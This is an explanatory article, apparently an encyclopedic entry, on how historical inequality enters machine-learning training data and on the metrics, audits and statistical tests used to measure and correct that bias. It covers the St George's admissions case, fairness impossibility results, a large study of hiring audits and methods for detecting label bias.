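# Algorithms that detect and correct historical bias in machine-learning training data

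## How past inequality enters training data, and how fairness is measured

A machine-learning model finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. A bank may train one on old loans, or an employer on old hiring decisions. If prejudice or unequal circumstances shaped those records, the model learns the effects. It may then treat people differently by race, sex, age or another protected attribute, a characteristic on which discrimination law or policy forbids unjustified differences in treatment. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have developed procedures that look for such bias in datasets and models and try to correct it. Using them requires knowing how the bias got into the data and which measure of fairness the correction should satisfy.

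The problem predates research on algorithmic fairness. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the initial screening of student applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates and wrote rules that mimicked them, hoping also to make the decisions more consistent. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human assessors, and its decisions matched theirs 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

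*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that the program inferred race from surname and place of birth because the application form did not ask about it. The program gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. IEEE Spectrum reports that the penalty for a non-European name could be 15 points and that the penalty for being a woman averaged three. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier, one of the two lecturers who reported the school, recalls asking an administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, a difference equal to the sum of the two penalties. Higher scores were worse, and the applicant went from interview to rejection.

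As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview this way. The Commission for Racial Equality published its findings on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted them, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988).

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. The 1979 trial could not have caught this fault because it compared the program with the selectors, so the program did better the more closely it copied their discrimination. Franglen tuned his rules by hand, and modern learning algorithms automate this tuning. A developer who checks the result only against more of the same records repeats the 1979 test and so cannot detect discrimination copied from them.

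### Four routes from history to a dataset

At St George's, the prejudice was in the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model is trained to predict. These were the selectors' own decisions. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from lending, in which loan officers turn down 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay. A model trained on those decisions learns that such people are bad applicants, because nothing in the data shows that they could have repaid.

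Past decisions can also keep people out of the data. Baumann (2025) points out in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that if courts have released fewer defendants from one group, there are fewer records of how its members behave after release. Similarly, a lender that refused most applicants from a district will have little data on which residents repay their loans. These are examples of under-representation, in which a group, or those of its members with a particular outcome, appear less often in the data than in the population.

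Bias enters training data in a third way when the quantity of interest is hard to record and someone substitutes one that is easier to record. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data show whom the police arrested again, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. A US health-care algorithm had the same flaw because it predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. Prejudiced judgements and poor substitutes both produce label bias, meaning that the labels differ from the true quantity of interest in a way that depends on group. Features can also be poor substitutes. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of measuring job stability by "days worked in the past three years", which counts against women who took maternity leave.

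Public debate gives a great deal of attention to people missing from training data, perhaps more than the problem deserves. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data of seven datasets, left the test data unchanged, and measured the effect. In Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, a model trained on undamaged data correctly identified high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised that gap to 9 points, and removing all of them raised it to 21. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners also raised it to 21, and relabelling all of them raised it to 55.

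False labels did the most harm in datasets with strong proxies, features from which a model can infer the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues also report that once a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training entirely tended to give a smaller gap than including it. This held in six of eight comparisons, but the difference exceeded its standard deviation in only one of the six, so the result is tentative. The experiment also removed examples from across whole groups. It did not test a dataset that lacks, for example, only a group's successful members, as might result from a history of selective refusals.

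Accurate records can also carry past inequality into training data. Suppose discrimination in hiring has left one group with lower incomes and less steady work, and its members default on loans more often as a result. A model trained on accurate records of those incomes and defaults will correctly predict the group's higher default rate and score the group lower.

Prejudiced labels depart from a true answer (this person would have repaid), so correcting them can make a model both fairer and more accurate. An accurate record of an unequal world has no such error to correct; it differs only from an idea of how the world should have been. Adriaensen and colleagues have to define their target in this case as a "normatively desirable world", which no dataset contains. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), following Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, makes the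 same distinction: better methods can often repair faulty collection, but the bias in data from an industry that systematically promoted men needs structural remedies, which are politically contested. A lender who corrects for the inequality will make some loans that, as things stand, are more likely to fail. Somebody has to decide whether to make those loans and who bears the loss, because statistics cannot settle either question.

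The routes also reinforce one another. Baumann describes how predictive policing can send more officers to a neighbourhood, where they make more arrests. Those arrests become training data and are used to justify sending even more officers, whatever the actual crime rate.

### Measuring fairness

Most measures of fairness start from the confusion matrix, a table that sorts predictions by whether they were correct. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict repayment, and "will repay" is the positive prediction. A true positive (TP) is someone the model approves who repays, and a false positive (FP) is someone it approves who defaults. A false negative (FN) is someone it rejects who would have repaid, and a true negative (TN) is someone it rejects who would have defaulted. The base rate is the share of a group that has the positive outcome, or (TP + FN) divided by the number of people in the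 group.

Each of the common criteria requires one or two ratios from this table to match across groups. In the formulas below, Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the prediction, and S is a score between 0 and 1. Each probability is calculated separately for each group.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | As a probability | From the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rate of favourable predictions | P(Ŷ = 1) | (TP + FP) / everyone |
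| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) and P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1) | TP / (TP + FP) |

Calibration applies to scores, not yes-or-no predictions. It requires P(Y = 1 given S = s) = s, so among people given a score of 70%, about 70% should have the outcome. As a fairness criterion, it has to hold within every group. Another measure, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

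The fairness criteria reflect different interests. An applicant who would repay a loan cares about equal opportunity, which concerns the chance of approval among people who would repay. The lender cares about precision, because it wants approved applicants to be equally likely to repay whatever group they belong to. Demographic parity ignores who would repay, which seems a defect if the labels are reliable but less so if they may be biased. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that equalised odds needs reliable ground truth, which is not always available. All the other criteria here also depend on the labels, so any errors in the labels affect them too. The St George's program agreed with the selectors about nearly everyone, so it might well have passed equal opportunity if their decisions had been used as the labels.

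### Why the criteria conflict

In most real cases, it is mathematically impossible to meet all of these fairness criteria at once. An example with two groups of 100 applicants shows why.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B would repay, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. A model with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups approves 40 of the 50 good borrowers in A and 16 of the 20 in B. If its precision is also 80% in both groups, the 40 correct approvals in A are 80% of all approvals there, so the model approves 50 people, 10 of them by mistake. In B, the 16 correct approvals imply 20 approvals, 4 of them mistakes. Together, the group sizes, base rates and these two requirements determine every cell of each group's table of correct and incorrect decisions.

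| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 |
| True negatives | 40 | 76 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |

The false positive rates are 20% in A and 5% in B, however sophisticated the model is, so a person who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in A as in B. Equal opportunity and predictive parity hold, but equalised odds fails, as does demographic parity, with an impact ratio of 0.4.

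The general rule, with p for the base rate, is

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but the repayment rate p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the model makes no false positives or approves nobody who would repay. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) concludes from it that a study reporting only one fairness metric can hide the trade-off a practitioner needs to see.

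Equalising the false positive rates removes one disparity but makes approvals in B less reliable. If B's rate is raised to 20%, the model approves 16 of B's 80 bad borrowers alongside the 16 good ones, so only half of its approvals in B are correct. The approval rates also still differ, at 50% in A and 32% in B. A group's approval rate is p times the true positive rate plus (1 − p) times the false positive rate, where p is the group's base rate. Under equalised odds, the gap in approval rates is therefore the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. It closes only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make its predictions useless for telling them apart.

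The same conflict arises with scores. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people with the positive outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people without it. They proved that all three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the loan example, let x be the average score of people with the positive outcome and y the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal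 or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

Much of this work was prompted by COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated. Both were right, and because reoffending rates in the data differed between the groups, the score could hardly have met both standards. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) note that researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s. They also prove that if two groups differ at all in their features, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, even when base rates are equal. Passing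 a checklist therefore never certifies a model as fair, though the proof does not show that the violated criterion is one anybody would care about.

How much of the conflict is real depends on why the base rates differ, which nobody can determine from the dataset alone. If B's 20% reflects prejudiced labels, and half its members would actually repay, then correcting the labels equalises the base rates and removes the conflict. If the 20% is accurate, the conflict will last as long as the inequality does, and somebody must choose which criterion to give up.

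### Meta-algorithms and where they intervene

There are several defensible fairness criteria and many kinds of model. Building a separate correction for every pairing is slow, though for a time researchers did roughly that. A meta-algorithm avoids this by wrapping around any ordinary learning method or by taking the fairness criterion as an input. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for an algorithm of the second kind, which lets the user supply one criterion or several at once.

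This is possible because the criteria for yes-or-no predictions share a form. Each compares groups on the probability of one event given another. Equal opportunity compares the probability of approval among people who would repay, and predictive parity compares the probability of repayment among people who are approved. Adjusting the model changes who is approved but not who would repay, so predictive parity, which is conditioned on approval, is harder to impose. Celis and colleagues point out that an earlier general framework could not handle it.

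Methods for correcting bias intervene at one of three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the predictions or decisions of an existing model. The choice often depends on what an organisation can access. One that bought its model from a vendor may have access only to the predictions, while one that publishes a dataset for others to use controls only the data.

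## Auditing a model and its training data

Before correcting a model, an organisation has to find out whether the model treats groups differently and, if so, whether the problem comes from the model or from its training data. An audit can start with only a list of decisions and the group each person belongs to. Later steps require running the model on new inputs or inspecting the data it was trained on.

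Before calculating anything, the auditor chooses which decision to examine, which groups to compare and which fairness criterion to apply. For a hiring tool, the decision might be the recommendation to interview someone, since the tool does not control the job offer. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes a review of 435 audit tools that divides an audit into seven stages. The first stages are identifying the possible harm and agreeing on the norms to apply, and data gathering comes later. This order matters because fairness criteria conflict, and an auditor who sees the results first can often find one criterion by which the model looks fair and another by which it looks unfair.

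### Comparing selection rates

The usual criterion in US hiring is the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, a disparity large enough to justify an investigation. It does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can argue that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

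With few applicants, a low ratio can easily arise by chance. Auditors therefore add a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce. If s_A and s_B are the selection rates, n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together, then

z = (s_A − s_B) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ).

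If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 applicants from group A and 35 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio is 0.70. The overall rate is 235 out of 500, or 47%, so the denominator of z is √(0.47 × 0.53 × (1/400 + 1/100)) = 0.056, and z = 0.15 / 0.056 = 2.7. This example meets both conditions, so it counts as adverse impact. The other two rows below each meet only one.

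| Selected in A | Selected in B | Impact ratio | z | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.7 | Adverse impact |
| 40 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.2 | Low ratio, but possibly chance |
| 20,000 of 40,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 5.4 | Real gap, but within the rule |

A subtler problem with combining the two conditions is that the z-test gives evidence that the rates differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. In the first row, A's rate is 50%, so the rule would tolerate 80% of that, or 40%, in B. B's rate is 5 percentage points lower than 40%, and the standard error of this shortfall is also about 5 points, so z is only about 1. The data are therefore weak evidence that B's rate is below what the rule allows, although they are good evidence that it is below A's.

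*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) presents tests for this second question. The auditor fixes a tolerable disparity in advance and chooses a test according to which mistake would be worse. For a formal finding, the auditor declares a violation only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the disparity is above the tolerance. For early warning, the auditor uses a more sensitive test, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms near the tolerance. A regulator accusing an employer would want the first test, and a company screening its own models would probably want the second.

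The 0.8 threshold is also losing its official standing in the US. FindLaw reports a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to drop the rule, though employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. According to the commission's summary of the plan, quoted in the National Law Review, other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change.

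An auditor who checks many jobs also has to correct for false positives. If an employer treated two groups identically in 1,000 positions, tests at the 5% level would still flag about 50 of them. The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes for flagging groups. The procedure uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances.

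1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold, and flag that test and every test before it.

An auditor testing five positions gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20, and compares them in order with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor flags the first three. Without the correction, the fourth would also be flagged. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

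### Four million job applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied these tests to a commercial system in use. Their data came from pymetrics, a company that builds hiring algorithms for employers, and covered 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The researchers counted applicants who scored above 0.5 as recommended and the rest as rejected, since an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at the lower-scoring ones.

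US guidelines apply to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact when they tested the recommendations that way. When all positions are combined, the recommendations look acceptable, because the lowest selection rate, 52.5% for Black applicants, is 0.90 of the highest, 58.3% for white applicants. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar combined result.

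| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Black applicants sent 25.9% of their applications, or about 40,000, to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The corresponding share for Asian applicants was 14.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by members of the team, incorrectly describes these shares of applications as shares of applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. If the models had recommended people at the most selected group's rate in the positions with adverse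 impact, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities that offset each other. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each type of job. The tool recommends 80 Black and 50 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 60 white applicants for finance jobs. Each group receives 110 recommendations from 200 applications, so the pooled impact ratio (one group's recommendation rate divided by the other's) is 1, even though the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.5.

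A disadvantaged group can even have a higher pooled acceptance rate if it applies more often to jobs that accept most applicants. Suppose one job accepts 90% of white and 70% of Black applicants, and another accepts 30% and 20%. Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. If 90 of 100 Black applicants choose the first job and white applicants divide evenly, the pooled rates are 65% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants.

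This matters for the annual bias audits of automated hiring tools that New York City requires under Local Law 144. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's sample calculation seems to merge data from different positions and employers, so a vendor could pass despite disparities like these in its records.

Pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers in a study it funded found that the seven models they inspected had been trained with a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so it is unknown why the results fell short of that aim. The people who applied for a job may have differed from those whose data the company used to balance the model, a problem Amsterdam also had with a welfare model.

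About 60% of applicants in the study have no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. The team had no names to infer race from and did not infer it by other means. It expects its counts to be too low because they exclude applicants of unknown race and positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. The percentages could be too high or too low, since people who disclose their race may differ from those who do not. The data also contain no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they are grounds for investigating these positions but cannot show that a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

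### Subgroups that nobody named in advance

Separating the jobs is not enough if the groups are too broad. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population that divides evenly by race and sex, and a model that accepts only Black men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
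| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and sex can find no disparity in a model that rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", and it can happen without intent. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested for it on real data in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. They trained models to have equal false positive rates across groups defined by each protected attribute separately, then searched for subgroups with unequal rates. On three of four datasets, these models had much larger subgroup disparities than models trained to be fair to subgroups. The exception was a dataset on law students, where fairness on single attributes also made the models nearly fair to subgroups.

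An auditor can check every combination of attributes only when there are few attributes, because d yes-or-no attributes produce 2^d combinations. With 18 attributes, there are 262,144. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), which presents software for finding the subgroup with the largest discrepancy, notes that the number of people in each subgroup shrinks as the number of subgroups grows. Some subgroups then have too little data for any reliable check, a limit that *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) also acknowledges.

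Nor can an auditor demand fairness for every conceivable set of people. Any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule on the protected attributes can define, and they weight each disparity by the subgroup's size:

unfairness = share of the population × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate|.

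For the Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A model passes if no subgroup exceeds a chosen limit. The weighting keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it can also hide large disparities that affect small minorities. With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up less than 1% of the population can never make the model fail, even if the model rejects all its members and accepts everyone else.

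To search for a subgroup that the model treats differently, the auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the second model does better than always guessing the more common decision, the auditor has found such a subgroup. In the example, someone who knows only race and sex can predict every decision.

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for unfair subgroups is essentially as hard as learning to predict in this way. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can succeed on every dataset, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. In practice, ordinary learning methods often find the subgroups anyway. But any disparity they find is only a lower bound on the worst one, so an auditor who finds none cannot be sure that none exists. In 2018, Kearns and colleagues checked how much such a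 search missed on data about violent crime in US communities, using only two attributes so that they could measure 400 subgroups one by one. The worst score was 0.028 in the original model and below 0.0028 after training for subgroup fairness, which suggests that the quicker search had not missed much there. The same check was infeasible with 18 attributes. They also measured fairness on the training data, so their results do not show that the improvement would carry over to new people.

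A related approach, multicalibration, requires scores to be calibrated in many subgroups at once.

Searching many subgroups also produces false alarms. Some are due to chance, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction helps with these, as does retesting a suspicious subgroup on fresh data. Others come from comparing a subgroup with the wrong baseline. Auditors of language models often report a special bias against a combination of identities if it fares worse than each identity does alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that two separate biases are enough to produce this result. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. Its ratings for a Muslim woman are then 5 points away from those for a Hindu man (by Pythagoras, since the two scales are separate dimensions). This gap is larger than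 the gap for either identity alone, even though the model has no additional bias against the combination.

Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets in which identities had separate effects but no combined ones. The usual method flagged an average of 66 of 738 subgroups per dataset. Their alternative predicts each subgroup's result by adding up the separate effects, and flags only subgroups that depart from that prediction. It averaged 0.09 false flags per dataset. It was less reliable on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, where it raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets. On 13 language models, the usual method flagged 7.1% of subgroups and theirs flagged 3.0%.

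These alarms are false only as claims that a combination of attributes adds bias of its own. The Muslim woman in the example does get worse ratings than the Hindu man, and an auditor measuring how badly the model treats her should count the whole difference. The distinction matters for repair because, if the biases merely add up, correcting them one attribute at a time may be enough.

### Paired tests

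A paired test changes only the signals of group membership and keeps everything else the same. This helps distinguish a model's reaction to group membership from its reaction to other differences between the groups, which selection rates cannot do. Researchers first used paired tests to study decisions made by people. Kun describes a version in which two closely matched testers who differ in ethnicity, for example, approach the same landlord, and the researchers repeat this many times to see whether one kind of tester does worse. In a correspondence study, the testers are fictitious applicants on paper. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani and colleagues cite the study's finding of discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

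Studies of human decision-makers need many pairs, because no two testers match perfectly and an employer cannot judge the same application twice independently. A model can score the same record any number of times, so Collier needed only one pair to measure the penalty in the St George's program. Paired tests also need no data on who was actually qualified, so biased labels cannot distort their results.

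Auditors can also use made-up examples to test rare combinations of identities, since they can create as many as the test requires. Rahul and colleagues wrote 10,000 fictional Indian personas and asked language models to answer questionnaires about them. By changing identities within the same persona, they confirmed a combined effect of gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 models. In 12 of the models, they also found a combined effect of caste and class that their ordinary comparison had too little data to detect.

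*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) extends the idea to every decision a system makes. The auditor separates merit features, such as education and working hours, from protected attributes and their close proxies. The auditor then changes the protected attributes and proxies to the values of the favoured groups, leaves the merit features alone and scores the person again. The difference between the two scores measures how much the changed inputs affected the score. If the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off, the decision goes to a human reviewer.

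Barach tried this on a model trained on Adult, the income dataset, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the applicant. Resetting the protected inputs raised one rejected applicant's score from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance. The method also lists the factors responsible, here sex, age and race, but it takes them from a separate, simplified model, and they account for only 21.5 points of the 38.1-point increase.

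According to Barach, a reviewer who started with the largest score changes would find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants in the first 5% of cases, compared with 6% for a reviewer who went by group membership. This comparison favours the method, because "wrongly rejected" here means that the same score change would have reversed the rejection. It does not show that reviewers would find people whom an independent judge considers victims of discrimination. Resetting the protected inputs also changed 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that became approvals. The rest were approvals that became rejections, which is surprising if the new values represent the favoured groups.

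Paired tests can reveal only the influence of the inputs that the auditor changes. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8, because education and working hours also differ between men and women. A simple paired test would not work on the pymetrics models, because their inputs are gameplay records with no name, sex or race to swap. The disparities in those models appeared only in the selection rates.

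### Checking the labels

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity depend on the labels, so an audit that uses them with biased labels can pass a biased model and fail a fair one. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified. Past recruiters recorded all 50 in A as qualified but only 25 of the 50 in B, and a new model reproduces their judgements exactly. The model passes on all three metrics because it matches every label, even though it rejects 25 qualified applicants in B.

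| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 50 | 50 |
| Recorded as qualified | 50 | 25 |
| Selected by the model | 50 | 25 |
| True positive rate, judged by the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by the records | 0% | 0% |
| Precision, judged by the records | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, judged by the truth | 100% | 50% |

The model has a perfect score on all three criteria but misses half the qualified people in B. Suppose a second model selects all 50 qualified people in each group. According to the records, 25 of its selections in B are mistakes, so its precision there is 50% and its false positive rate is 25 out of 75, or 33%. An auditor who trusts the records would reject the second model and keep the biased one.

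The impact ratio does not depend on labels, and the first model's ratio of 0.5 would flag it. But the ratio would also be 0.5 if only 25 people in B were truly qualified, so it cannot show whether the records are wrong. The same uncertainty applies to the pymetrics models, because their positive examples are an employer's current staff. A model can be very good at recognising people who resemble the staff and still repeat any bias in how those staff were hired.

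An auditor who suspects the labels therefore has to examine them directly. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested one way to do this in February 2026. An influence function estimates how a model's error on one example would change if a particular training example had slightly more weight. Retraining the model without each example in turn would give a similar answer, but it would take far too long. For a training example j and a test example k, the estimate is

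influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j).

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example, and ∇L is its gradient, which describes how that error changes with the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means extra weight on j would increase the error on k. If a training example increases the error on many of the cases the model gets wrong, its label may be false.

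The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model on the suspect labels.
2. Collect the test examples that it classifies wrongly.
3. Calculate the influence of every training example on each of these errors, and take the average.
4. Send the training examples with the highest averages to a person who can check their labels.

Jørgensen and colleagues first tested the method on images of handwritten 4s and 9s, after relabelling 20% of the 9s in the training data as 4s. At one cut-off, it caught almost 90% of the false labels and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. They then tested it on chest X-rays, after changing 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. False labels again tended to have higher influence, but many correct ones also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training examples had false labels.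 The full Hessian of the larger X-ray model was too big to compute, so they used only its last layer, which may partly explain the weaker result.

The experiments differ from an audit for historical bias in two ways. The false labels depended on the digit or the diagnosis, not on a demographic group. The researchers also altered only the training labels, so the test labels still identified the model's errors reliably. In an ordinary hiring or lending dataset, the training and test labels come from the same past decisions. If those decisions wrongly rejected a qualified applicant and the model does too, its prediction matches the label, and the case is missing from the list of errors in step 2.

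Other methods don't need a clean test set. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapts Confident Learning to images in which people have outlined an object, such as a skin lesion. The method divides the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. It counts a suspected error where the model confidently disagrees with the given label. Comparing groups shows which have the highest rate of suspected errors, and the direction of the errors shows whether annotators drew the outlines too wide or too tight. A single score for how well a model's outlines match the given ones can miss such a pattern.

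The method relies on disagreement between the labels and a model trained on them. If annotators made the same mistake for nearly everyone in a group, and the model can recognise the group from the image, the model may learn the mistake and agree with the labels. A confident disagreement can also be the model's error, so Parikh and colleagues describe their results as proxy estimates. In a dataset of skin lesions with a single outline per image, they could not say whether disparities between lighter and darker skin came from the labels. Finding out would require a second set of outlines, drawn by people who had not seen the first.

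## Obtaining and using data on protected attributes

Almost every test in an audit compares groups, and most corrections treat one group's data or predictions differently from another's. Both require an organisation to know which group each person belongs to, and often it does not. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for a car loan or credit card about their race, although most mortgage lenders must ask. EU data protection law makes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories. These rules aim to prevent discrimination by keeping such information from decision-makers, but they also make discrimination hard to measure.

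One long-running US source of data on protected attributes is ending. Large companies have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category since 1966. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to drop the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission used the reports to look for signs of discrimination, but they counted employees, not applicants, so nobody could have audited a hiring model with them alone.

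### Asking, linking and inferring

The most direct way to obtain data on protected attributes is to ask people for it. An employer can put the question on a separate, optional form and keep the answers away from whoever makes the decision. But not everyone answers, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from a group. If half of the selected applicants fill in the form and only a quarter of the rejected ones do, the records will contain 20 selections among 35 people, a rate of 57% instead of 40%. Asking before the decision helps, though confident applicants may still be more likely to answer.

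An organisation can also match its records to a database that already holds the attribute. Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, for example, record race when people register to vote. Matching on names and dates of birth produces some false matches and misses anyone who is not in the second database. Voter rolls omit all non-citizens and many young people.

When neither works, US analysts often estimate race instead. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation published in 2009 for work on health care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later used it to examine car lending. BISG combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname and on where members of each racial group live:

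P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(area given race).

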